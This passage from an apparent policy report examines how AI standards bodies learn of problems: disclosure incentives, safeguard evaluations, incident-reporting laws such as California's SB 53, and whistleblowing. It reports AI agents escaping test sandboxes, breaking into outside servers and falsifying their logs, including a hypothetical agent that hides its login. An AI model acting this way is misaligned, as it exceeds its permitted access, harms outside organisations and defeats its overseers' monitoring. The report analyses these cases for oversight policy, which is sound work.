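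Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, looked at whether developers reported dangerous capabilities both before and after adding safeguards. They found that companies rarely did both:

| Developer and models | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes, for a "low-refusal" version | No |
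| Google, Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes, but without exact refusal rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 (chemical, biological and nuclear risks) | Unclear | Unclear |
| Alibaba, Qwen2 | No | A brief test |
| DeepSeek, V3 | No | No |

Bowen and colleagues then ran a small experiment to show why this matters. They tested four models on chemistry knowledge that could help someone make weapons. They also sent them 39 dangerous chemistry requests and used another AI system to judge whether the models complied.

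- GPT-4o and o1 knew the most, with 70–75% accuracy, compared with about 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.
- GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests, and the other three with 10–15%.

A committee that saw only the knowledge scores would group o1 with GPT-4o and might require the same safeguards for both. If it saw only the refusals, o1 would look about as safe as Claude and Gemini, although it would be more dangerous if somebody got around its safeguards. The committee would need both results to see that GPT-4o needed better safeguards and that the priority for o1 was to stop people from stealing the model or removing its safeguards.

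The experiment is too small to rank the models, as Bowen and colleagues acknowledge. It covers only chemistry, and they had no access to versions without safeguards. They estimated each model's knowledge from multiple-choice questions that the safeguards rarely blocked. The survey of developers covers only models from 2024 or earlier, and practice may have changed since. The survey also does not show why the companies left results out, but the effect on a committee would be the same whether a developer wanted to hide a result or had never thought to produce it.

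Outside evaluators also mostly tested the versions with safeguards, possibly because they could not get access to the others. An evaluator with honest, independent judgment may still be able to test only what the developer gives it access to.

### Framing and delay

An issue can reach the wrong people because of the words a developer uses, as happened with OpenAI's email to Services Australia. Vague technical terms can also make results look more reassuring, or more comparable, than they are. Bowen and colleagues found that Anthropic had not said how often a "low-refusal" model refuses requests. Meta had described some tests as "without guardrails" although the models still refused requests. If a model refuses some questions in a capability test, its score will understate what it can do.

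Meta published a single sentence about its chemical, biological and nuclear tests of Llama 3.1, saying it had detected no "meaningful uplift" in what malicious actors could do. This may well have been true, but a standards committee could not tell from this how much uplift Meta would have considered meaningful or how thoroughly it had tested.

Late information from developers is a bigger problem for standards bodies than for most others who use it, because standards bodies work in cycles. Information that arrives a month late may miss the public enquiry on a draft standard and have to wait for the next version. ISO reviews its standards every five years, so a short delay at the wrong time could keep an issue out of a standard for that long. A developer on the committee knows the timetable and could time its disclosures around it, though most delays probably have ordinary causes, such as legal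 review.

### Flooding with detail

Too much information can also hide a problem. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how this happens when US agencies write rules. Interested parties send letters, memos, formal comments and petitions, call meetings, and threaten appeals. The law requires the agency to consider all of this, but does not require the senders to keep it short or sort out what is relevant. Groups with less money gradually drop out because they cannot afford to read everything, and then nobody is left to point out what is wrong or irrelevant.

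Wagner calls the result "information capture". In older theories of capture, an industry wins over the officials or wears down their resistance. Under information capture, an agency can lose control of the outcome even if its staff are determined to resist and no company is trying to manipulate it. Each company may just be sending everything that could help its case.

Her argument is about American law, and a standards committee can set page limits. But committees rely on volunteers, who have even less time to read than agency staff. The professional researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 worth of free AI to analyse the records of that one incident. Volunteers who received the same files without that help might have learned very little.

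A standards body can suffer at once from too much information, which worries Wagner, and too little, which worries Coglianese and colleagues. It may have thousands of pages on how well a model performs and nothing on how often staff ignored an alert. One of Wagner's remedies is to make participants process their information before they submit it. For AI, that would give the developer more control over what to leave out, so a committee would also need somebody who could check the summary against the full records.

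### Why silence does not give a firm away

Economists have argued that withholding information should not work. If a firm says nothing, outsiders can assume that the truth is bad, so every firm except the worst has a reason to speak up. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Not Only What but also When*, trace this "unravelling" result to work from around 1980, including separate 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom.

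Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, explains it with students' grades. Suppose that grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and that students can show an employer their transcript. At first only those with at least 3.8 show theirs. The employer assumes that a student who shows nothing has the average of the rest, 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then does better by showing their transcript. Once they do, the average of the remaining students drops to 2.45, so those between 2.45 and 2.9 show theirs too. This continues until only a student with 2.0 has nothing to gain from showing a transcript.

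The result holds only if everyone knows that the firm has the information, disclosure itself puts no burden on the firm, and outsiders can verify what the firm says. If showing a transcript were as burdensome as losing a quarter of a grade point, for example, students below 2.5 would not show theirs.

The assumption that everyone knows the firm has the information matters most for AI incidents. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news even when competitors could not use it. As Smith explains, one reason is that outsiders may not know whether the firm has any news, and a firm without news cannot prove that it has none. Outsiders who hear nothing therefore cannot assume the worst. They have to judge silent firms by the average of those that are hiding something and those that have nothing to say, so a firm with bad news can hide among the others.

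In the grades example, suppose that one in ten students never received a transcript and cannot prove it. Smith's equation then gives a cut-off of about 2.48, so nearly a quarter of the students who do have transcripts hide them. Pretending to lack information is easier when more people really do lack it. If half the students have no transcript, the cut-off rises to about 2.83 and 41% of the others hide theirs.

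When a developer has reported no near misses, a standards body cannot tell from the outside whether none occurred, one occurred but nobody noticed, or staff noticed one and kept quiet.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that developers run 100 large projects in a year. Twenty have a serious near miss, and developers notice ten of these but report none. Only 10 of the 100 silent projects are hiding something, so outsiders can't treat silence as a sign of concealment. They can reasonably conclude only that any one project has a 20% chance of having had a near miss. A developer that admits to one raises this to 100% for its own project, which makes it look worse than its silent competitors unless there is some reward or protection for honesty.

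Better monitoring would help a little. If developers noticed 18 of the 20 near misses, silence would be more suspicious, but in 82 cases out of 100 the silent developer would still be hiding nothing. Near misses differ from grades mainly in that every student has a grade, while most projects have nothing to report. A standards body could narrow this difference by asking every developer to report regularly how many near misses it noticed, even if there were none, and how it searched for them. Every developer would then have a number, so a refusal to give it would be informative. Outsiders would still need a way to check the number, because otherwise a developer with ten near misses could report zero.

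The theory also suggests that companies can benefit from delaying disclosure. Guttman and colleagues modeled a manager who may learn up to two facts about a firm over two periods and can choose when to disclose them. If the manager discloses only one fact, the final share price is at least as high when the disclosure comes late, because investors wonder whether the manager is hiding the other fact. A manager who knew a slightly disappointing second fact early on would have gained by disclosing it then, so early silence makes it more likely that the manager has no second fact to hide. The model assumes that disclosures are truthful and that the manager cares only about the share price. The result may not carry over to AI incidents, where people often get angry about a late report, but standards bodies cannot count on outsiders to punish every delay.

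### Extra channels may add little

A standards body worried about missing issues might add more ways of hearing about them. How much a new channel helps depends on whether it needs the developer's cooperation. The numbers in the following calculation are illustrative, not estimates of how real channels perform.

Suppose a standards body relies on practitioners' inquiries, voluntary incident reports and staff who monitor what developers publish, and each channel has a 40% chance of catching a given issue. If the channels are independent, all three miss the issue 21.6% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), so at least one catches it 78.4% of the time. Now suppose each channel has that 40% chance only when the developer discloses the issue in some form, which happens half the time, and otherwise has no chance. The chance that at least one channel catches the issue then falls by half, to 39.2%.

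| Channels | Chance of catching the issue |
|---|---|
| Three that do not need disclosure | 1 − 0.6³ = 78.4% |
| Three that need disclosure | 0.5 × (1 − 0.6³) = 39.2% |
| Four that need disclosure | 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁴) = 43.5% |
| Three that need disclosure and one independent channel | 1 − (1 − 0.392) × 0.6 = 63.5% |

A fourth channel that depends on disclosure raises the chance of finding an issue by only about four percentage points, while an independent one raises it by 24. No number of dependent channels could raise that chance above 50%, because they all fail when the developer doesn't disclose the issue.

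The calculation makes four assumptions:

- The developer makes one decision, which opens or closes all the dependent channels at once.
- Once the developer has disclosed the issue, each of these channels catches or misses it regardless of what the others do.
- The independent channel works equally well whether or not the developer discloses.
- All channels are equally good, at 0.4.

The first assumption matters a great deal. If the developer decided separately for each channel, three channels would catch 48.8% of issues instead of 39.2%, and a fourth would raise this to 59%. Decisions could be separate if different teams dealt with different channels, or if an employee raised an issue on a committee without asking the legal department. The original calculation would be more accurate for a company with strict central control over what its staff can say.

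The last assumption favors independent channels, since an outsider usually sees less than the developer does. But an independent channel can be worth adding even if it is much weaker. With a probability of 0.1, it would raise the total to 45.3%, slightly more than a fourth dependent channel with a probability of 0.4 would. The two would raise the total equally if the independent channel's probability were about 0.07.

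An independent channel has less of an advantage over a dependent one when developers disclose more. If they disclosed 90% of issues, a fourth dependent channel would bring the share of issues found to 78.3%, and an independent one would bring it to 82.3%. The average disclosure rate can also hide low disclosure of serious issues. Suppose developers disclose most minor issues but only one in ten serious ones. Three dependent channels would then catch 7.8% of the serious issues, and adding an independent channel would raise this to 44.7%. Nobody outside the companies knows which case is closest to the truth.

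### When it makes sense to rely on developers

Developers often know the risks best, which is an argument for cooperating closely with them. The FDA's failed search for added nicotine shows how hard it can be to find out something that a company already knows. The argument is most convincing when a standards body is deciding how to fix a problem, because developers know which safeguards are practical, how long they take to build and what else they might break. There is less reason to rely on developers to establish whether a problem exists, since they may prefer not to find out. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had the evidence for weeks without knowing there was a problem.

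Developers also have reasons to share what they know. Smith notes that managers often disclose bad news, more often than the standard models can explain. They may want a reputation for openness or fear a lawsuit if they stay silent. Coglianese and colleagues add that firms that often deal with a regulator need it to believe them, and that a firm may provide information to shape a rule it expects anyway. Large makers of dietary supplements, for example, gave the FDA information because they hoped its rules would stop less responsible competitors.

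These incentives work best when the facts are likely to come out anyway, when rules are coming, or when a firm expects the rules to favor it over its rivals. When OpenAI disclosed its role in the July attack, for example, it could expect investigators to keep looking. The incentives are much weaker for a near miss that harmed no one and is known to only a few employees. A standards body can strengthen these incentives by crediting firms that come forward, or by making clear that it will write a rule with or without their help.

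Developers sometimes have legitimate reasons not to report results. A detailed report on how well a model helps with chemical weapons could help someone who wants to build them. Even producing the results can be risky, because a developer may have to train a version of the model that refuses no requests, and somebody could steal it. Bowen and colleagues think that strict security can deal with the risk of theft. They also see a reason to report how well safeguards work even when the model could not do anything dangerous if the safeguards were removed, which is that the same safeguards may later have to protect a more capable model. A developer may see little point in such a report if it thinks one good argument for a model's safety is enough.

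Security is a good reason not to publish a result, but a weaker reason to withhold it from everyone. Bowen and colleagues suggest that developers give full results confidentially to a government body, such as an AI safety institute, which would then publish a summary. A developer could tell the public whether a model had crossed a certain threshold without giving its exact score. The government body would need good security of its own, and some developers might reasonably doubt that its security was good enough.

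Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle for standards committees, because many of their members work for competing firms. A developer is right not to show such a committee how it trains its models. Coglianese and colleagues argue that regulators need some secrecy to get information at all. Firms and employees speak more freely if nobody can identify them, and a regulator can protect them by using a tip only after confirming it elsewhere. But outsiders then cannot check what the regulator heard or how it responded. A trusted intermediary could remove the names and technical details and pass on only the issue, much as NASA does with pilots' reports.

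The argument for secrecy is weakest for the number of near misses a developer found and the time its staff took to respond, because these figures would be useless to an attacker and of very little use to a competitor.

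## Incident reports from AI developers, required and voluntary

Until recently, the law rarely required AI developers to report incidents. Since January 2026, California has required frontier developers to report some incidents to the state, and the EU imposes a similar duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Australia has announced plans for one. Developers have also made some voluntary arrangements to tell each other about problems. How much this helps standards bodies depends on which incidents the rules cover and whether the recipients of the reports share what they learn.

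### California's reporting duty

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The company must report every "critical safety incident", a term that covers four situations:

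- somebody gets unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or copies them, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this kills or injures someone;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such deception.

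A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user.

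A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report to Cal OES needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. By contrast, a nuclear plant's written report must explain the cause and the planned corrections. An AI developer that works out the cause later may amend its report but does not have to.

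SB 53 therefore covers internal models but leaves out most near misses. The legislature seems to have intended this. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, amendments to the bill reduced some categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm". Only the deception category still applies when nobody is hurt. The change spares companies from reporting trivial events, but it also excludes near misses like those at Dulles and Davis-Besse, which came before the disasters and would have been the most useful events to report.

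The penalty for failing to report is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. All frontier developers have to report, but the penalty clause applies only to large ones, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. For a company just above that threshold, the maximum fine per violation is 0.2% of revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share.

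Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so journalists and competitors cannot demand copies. But SB 53 does not stop the state from using a report against the company that filed it.

### New York, the EU and Australia's plan

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act resembles SB 53, and amendments in early 2026 brought the two closer. The main difference for incident reporting is New York's 72-hour deadline. Reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Kwon and Casper note that New York also makes developers register, so officials know which companies the law covers, but not which internal systems those companies have.

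Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. Their developers must track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

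The EU's Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay", which apply to the developers that have signed it. They have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. They then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Code asks for an analysis of the root cause and for any related patterns, such as data on near misses. This is much closer to what a standards committee would want than the short and plain statement that California requires. But the Code asks for near misses only as background to an incident that has already done serious harm.

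Australia's plan is still only a proposal. The table compares it with the three laws.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code) | Australia (proposal only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | Close to California's | Serious harm to people, property, infrastructure, the environment or fundamental rights | Break-ins by agents and misaligned behaviour |
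| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days for signatories of the Code | Fixed period, length not settled |
| Recipient | Cal OES | Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Probably a new regulator |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law | Confidential summaries of internal risks | Officials must protect trade secrets | "Limited use" protection under study |
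| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Not settled |
| Near misses | Only if the model deceived its developer | Probably as in California | Only as background to a serious incident | Protection for reporting them under study |
| Internal models | Yes | Yes | Yes, but with unclear limits | Probably |

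### A break-in that harms nobody

Whether a developer has to report an incident can depend heavily on what triggers the requirement. Suppose a developer is testing how well an unreleased agent can find software flaws. On 1 March 2027 the agent leaves its sandbox, logs in to a car-parts supplier's server with a password it found online, looks at a list of files and leaves. It changes nothing and harms nobody. The developer's staff discover the break-in on 5 March and realise at once what happened.

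The developer would probably not have to report the break-in to California, because the agent did not touch any model weights and the break-in caused no death, injury or catastrophic harm. The same is probably true for New York.

Suppose the agent also altered its own log to hide the login, which is realistic because OpenAI's agents sometimes falsified their records. The deception category could apply, but only if the episode showed a materially increased risk of a catastrophe. One employee could reasonably argue that an agent that breaks into a company and hides the evidence shows such a risk, while another could object that it only read a list of brake pads. The developer makes the initial decision, much as a device maker decides whether a failure was serious enough to report to the FDA. If it decides to report, it has until 20 March in California and 8 March in New York.

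Whether the EU would require a report is less clear, even without the altered log. The break-in fits none of the harms in the Act's definition, unless the files contained personal data and the agent's access broke data protection law. But the Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches also covers cyberattacks, so a cautious signatory might report the break-in by 10 March.

The developer might also argue that the duty does not apply to the model. According to Kwon and Casper, the Act covers general-purpose models once their developer integrates them into an AI system, but it exempts systems made solely for scientific research. Lawyers could dispute at length whether a prototype in a security test is an integrated system or a research system.

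Of the four plans, only Australia's would clearly cover the break-in, because it includes break-ins by agents even if they cause no damage. The Medicare case prompted the plan.

The Medicare case exposes another gap in SB 53, which does not require developers to notify organisations that their models break into. OpenAI told Services Australia about the break-in 30 days after discovering it. If SB 53 had covered the incident, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report it, but the report would have gone to emergency officials in California.

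California's law sets no minimum for how closely developers must monitor their own tests. Large developers must describe in a published framework how they identify critical safety incidents, but they choose the method. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August OpenAI asked for a stricter rule, which would require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That wording would fit the car-parts break-in quite well. A duty to monitor might also have led OpenAI to discover the Medicare break-in sooner.

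### Where a report goes next

Cal OES must review every incident report from a developer and may review reports from the public. SB 53 does not require the agency to investigate the cause of an incident, warn other developers or reply to the report. By comparison, when a pilot reports a hazard to NASA, NASA alerts whoever can fix it.

Cal OES and the attorney general may forward reports to the legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government, but they must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. The list of recipients does not mention private standards bodies. They could send a report to NIST, a federal agency, which could use what it learns in its guidance. This is the most direct route from an incident report in California to a body that writes AI standards, and it depends on an official deciding to forward the report.

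Everyone else will have to rely on an annual report that Cal OES must produce for the legislature and the governor from 1 January 2027, with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents it has reviewed. Aggregation works well for pilots' reports, which arrive by the thousand. But if a handful of developers report three incidents in a year, a summary that protects their identities may reveal little beyond the total. A committee writing requirements for sandboxes would want more detail, such as how each agent escaped.

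Under SB 53, California could also stop receiving reports. Cal OES may designate a federal law or guidance document whose reporting rules are at least roughly as strict as SB 53's, and a developer can then comply with that instead, even if it does not require any report to California.

New York's new office is also supposed to issue annual reports. The EU's arrangement looks better for standards in principle, because the AI Office is part of the Commission, which also requests the standards that support the AI Act. If the AI Office saw the same failure at three developers, its staff could raise it with colleagues who deal with CEN and CENELEC, or propose a change to the Code of Practice. But the Act sets no deadline for this, and the confidentiality rules could make it hard for staff to explain to a committee why action is needed.

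It is too early to judge these systems by their results. The state's page for the reporting portal, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, explains that developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially, but it does not summarize the reports or give the number received. The first official figures should therefore come in 2027, and a low number could simply reflect the narrow definition.

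### What California learned from a subpoena

California's best-known figure on AI incidents came from an investigation of OpenAI. In September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed the company about the attack on Hugging Face and other security incidents, and on 16 November he sued it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

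The complaint also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. It says the company answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputes the state's overall account. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, a spokesperson said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the suit seemed to single it out for something every major developer had found. No court has ruled on the allegations.

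The complaint and OpenAI's technical report seem to differ on how OpenAI found out about the July attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. In the technical report, OpenAI described an internal alert that led its staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials. A detailed report filed soon after the attack would have given everyone a fixed account to check.

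The figure of 80 is also hard to compare with the tens of thousands of security incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating, because "losing control" is presumably a much narrower category. The reports required by SB 53 would not necessarily have revealed either number. If none of the 80 cases injured anyone, the law may not have required developers to report most of them.

### California's proposed changes

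Two days after the lawsuit, Governor Gavin Newsom presented recommendations from a state agency and four outside experts. The recommendations would expand incident reporting, shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and let the state order a developer to shut down a dangerous model, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They are not binding, and legislators could not propose bills until they returned in December.

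California's shorter deadline of 48 hours would help officials respond to an incident but would do less for standards, because a developer may not know what happened by then, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. The EU's series of reports is more useful to a standards body because the final report comes after the developer has had time to find the cause. California could get both benefits by requiring a follow-up to the 48-hour notice.

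Another recommendation would connect incidents to rules more directly. After each shutdown order, Cal OES would have to investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency. SB 53 does not require this. The recommendation would apply only to the most serious cases, though. An agent reading a supplier's file list, for example, would not lead to a shutdown.

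Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would also set baseline safety standards for developers itself. The government that receives the incident reports would then also write the requirements, and officials could act on a confidential report without having to show it to a committee that includes the developer's competitors. Outsiders would find it harder to check whether the evidence justified a new rule.

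### Voluntary exchanges between developers

Developers can also tell each other about problems without being legally required to, mainly through their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. Members can probably be franker with each other than with the public, and their engineers will understand a technical warning without much explanation. The arrangement resembles INPO, through which the nuclear industry shares information, but the forum has no inspectors to check whether members act on what they learn.

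The events of 2026 are a discouraging test of this channel. OpenAI is a member, but it has not mentioned warning the other members when its agents began to escape in May. A warning then would have let them check their own sandboxes well before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI may have given a private warning that nobody has mentioned.

Newer schemes are meant to improve on this. The Shared AI Findings Exchange of August 2026 sets deadlines for sharing but gives companies no legal protection for what they share. Singapore has proposed a pilot, and in October 2026 a group of scientists called for an incident registry. A registry would be more useful to standards bodies than a members-only exchange if outsiders could search it, as they can search NASA's database of pilots' reports. But if contributions are voluntary, the registry will leave out incidents developers are unwilling to admit.

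### Whether companies keep their promises to share

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to share information with governments and other companies about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how well the companies had kept their commitments.

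They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, which gave 480 scores for the 16 companies. Four indicators dealt with sharing information:

- whether the company shares information with other companies;
- whether it shares information with governments;
- whether it takes part in a forum or other mechanism for sharing;
- whether that forum or mechanism shares information about risks.

A company scored a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. The average total across all eight commitments was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six Frontier Model Forum members took the top six places, each with at least 60%.

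The method is fair in that every company could raise its score by publishing more, but a zero can mean either that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without publishing evidence. This is a particular problem for information sharing, since a company that gives a government a confidential warning may not be free to announce it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that the companies had never promised to publish proof for most of the commitments. A score can also be too high, because a company can easily document that it belongs to a forum, but outsiders cannot see whether it ever tells the forum anything important.

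The study therefore cannot establish how much information the companies shared, and its most useful finding may be that outsiders could not tell. The White House had created no way to monitor the promises. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what would count as evidence, and that companies publish a report on what they have done, for example after six months. OpenAI scored high in the study but was still silent in spring 2026 about escapes from a test environment, which seem to be the kind of information the companies had committed to share.

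*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored what companies had promised in 12 safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not doing what at least one competitor already does.

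These scores measure written commitments, so a company might do more or less in practice than it promises. The scoring also involved judgment, and its benchmark comes from industries with decades of experience. Two findings still matter for incident reporting. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, the risks a standards body is least likely to hear about elsewhere. Many promises also contained phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", so an outsider could not tell whether the company had kept them.

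SB 53 may make developers' commitments even vaguer, because a large developer now faces a fine of up to $1 million if it fails to comply with its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. A company that promises to share information "where appropriate" takes on almost no legal risk, unlike one that promises to tell other developers about every sandbox escape within a week. A standard that specified the minimum content of such a promise would remove the advantage of being vague.

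### Should the law protect companies that report?

A company deciding whether to report an incident has to compare the consequences of reporting it with those of hiding it. If the company thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that anyone will discover a hidden incident, the most it can expect to lose in fines under SB 53 is $100,000 (a tenth of the $1 million maximum). If its lawyers expect a report to add more than that to the cost of lawsuits, hiding the incident is cheaper. Under the EU's rules, the same odds and a fine of €15 million give an expected loss of €1.5 million. The calculation leaves out the damage to the company's reputation if somebody exposes the cover-up, and that damage could be much larger than either fine.

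The lawsuit against OpenAI shows why lawyers might worry about disclosing incidents. Among other things, the state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The public knows about those signs largely because OpenAI described them in its technical report in August. A developer that had published only a paragraph would have given the state less evidence, and other developers have surely noticed. This is the argument for a rule like the one Australia is considering, which would limit how the authorities can use what a company tells them.

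The objection is that such a rule could protect negligence. California alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. If that is true, it would be wrong for the company to escape responsibility by reporting what it did. The FAA's head made a similar complaint about pilots in 1979. The argument for leniency is weaker for companies, because a company may have saved time and money by running a careless test, while a pilot gains nothing from an honest mistake and risks losing a livelihood by reporting it.

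Aviation dealt with the objection by limiting the protection, so the FAA can still act on evidence from other sources. That condition is harder to apply to AI because nearly all the other evidence of an agent's escape is in the developer's own logs, whereas air traffic control radar provides separate evidence that a pilot flew at the wrong altitude. If the authorities can demand the logs as soon as they read the report, the developer gets very little protection. If they can't, the report could prevent them from obtaining the best evidence of negligence. A law on protected reporting has to say whether the authorities can demand the logs, because the term "limited use" alone does not settle it.

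One possible answer is for the law to protect reports of near misses but not reports of harmful incidents. It could protect a report and the related logs if the agent harmed nobody outside the company, and the developer reported within a few days and had not ignored an earlier warning of the same kind. Under that rule, OpenAI could have safely reported its agents' first escape in May 2026. A report of the attack on Hugging Face would not have been protected, because the attack had a victim and followed several alerts.

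This would give up some accountability for careless tests that happen to end well, but regulators would hear about cases they would otherwise probably never learn of, and so could not have punished. As in aviation, partial protection might be enough to keep reports coming. But pilots send their reports to NASA, which cannot punish them. Cal OES cannot sue developers either, but the attorney general can, and may handle the same reports under SB 53.

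## Public monitoring, independent testing and audits of AI

Standards bodies can also learn about AI problems from people who do not speak for the developer, including journalists, academics, government testers, auditors and the developer's employees. NTIA's *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024) points out that outsiders can run some evaluations without the developer's help but need access to parts of the system for more thorough ones. The table starts with the channels that need the least cooperation from developers.

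| Channel | What it needs from the developer | What a standards body can get |
|---|---|---|
| Incident databases and published research | Nothing, if outsiders can see the event or use the product | Everything, because it is public |
| Whistleblowers | Nothing, but the company may punish them | Usually only what a regulator passes on |
| Flaw reports from researchers | A released product, and sometimes permission to test it | Whatever the researcher is free to share |
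| Government testing | Early access, often to versions without safeguards | Whatever the government publishes or passes on |
| Audits | Internal records, models and interviews with staff | Usually a summary |
| Embedded evaluators | Desks, accounts and daily contact with staff | Reports, after redactions |

Apart from whistleblowers, the people who need less cooperation generally see less.

### Incident databases and published research

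The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, relies on people to submit links to reports of harm, or near harm, involving AI systems. Anyone can submit a link. Editors check each submission and group all reports about the same event under one incident number. By 2025 the database held more than 1,000 incidents.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a more automated incident monitor. Its software searches news articles, picks out those about AI incidents or hazards, and groups the ones that seem to describe the same event. It can cover far more news than volunteers can, but it makes sorting mistakes that a careful editor would catch.

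Both databases mostly miss incidents that journalists don't report. Neither could have picked up the Medicare break-in from the news until the Australian prime minister announced it. Early reports can also be wrong, as Hugging Face's guesses about its attacker were. Editors can correct an entry later, but a committee that has already read it might not reread it.

News coverage also affects which kinds of incidents appear in databases. A famous company's chatbot insulting a customer is easy to report, but an agent's escape from a sandbox at a little-known company goes unreported unless someone discloses it. A committee that ranked its priorities by the number of database entries would therefore be ranking them partly by their news appeal.

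A standards committee can read and quote everything in a public database of AI incidents compiled from news reports, so confidentiality isn't a problem. However, journalists seldom learn which safeguard failed or what the developer knew beforehand, so an entry may be enough to identify an issue but of little help in drafting a requirement.

Published research can examine a model in more depth when anyone can use it. Bowen and colleagues, for example, compared four models' knowledge of dangerous chemistry with how readily they provided it, without any special access. Researchers cannot do this with a model that only the developer's staff use, so they largely have to trust the developer's own test results. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld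 a negative finding.

### Employees who speak up

Employees can notice a problem without the company's permission, and may know more about it than any outside tester could, as the FDA found with tobacco. But they have a lot to lose by reporting it, so whether they do depends largely on whom the law protects.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. They can tell the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report.

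An engineer who sees an agent leave its sandbox may not qualify for whistleblower protection if safety is not part of her job. An older California law protects employees in general when they report suspected violations of the law to the government. That law helps less if the company has broken no rule, and OpenAI seems to have broken none by staying silent about the Medicare break-in.

Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have applied to breaches of the AI Act. They protect contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. People can report inside the company, to an authority or, in some circumstances, to the public. The AI Office also runs an anonymous reporting channel.

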